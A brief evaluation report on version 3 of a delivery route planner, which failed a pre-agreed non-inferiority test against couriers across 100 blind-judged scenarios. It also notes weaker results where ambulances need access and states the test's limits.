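> Version 3 of the delivery planner did not pass. In 100 sealed scenarios, judges found the planner's route acceptable in 84 and a courier's route acceptable in 90. The difference was −6 points, with a 95% interval from −14.2 to +2.2. The testers had agreed beforehand that the planner would pass only if the whole interval was above −10. The test does not establish that the planner is worse than couriers, or that it is nearly as good. The planner did worst in the ten scenarios where ambulances need access. In seven of them, judges accepted the courier's route and rejected the planner's. The planner committed no serious violations, but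 ten scenarios are too few to show that it would rarely obstruct an ambulance. For each verdict, at least seven of ten judges had to agree, and they did not know whether a courier or the planner had taken the route. The testers excluded no scenarios. They did not measure how closely the planner's routes resemble couriers' routes or whether judges can tell them apart. These results apply to version 3 in the four kinds of situation tested, and the scenarios do not reflect how often each kind occurs in real deliveries.
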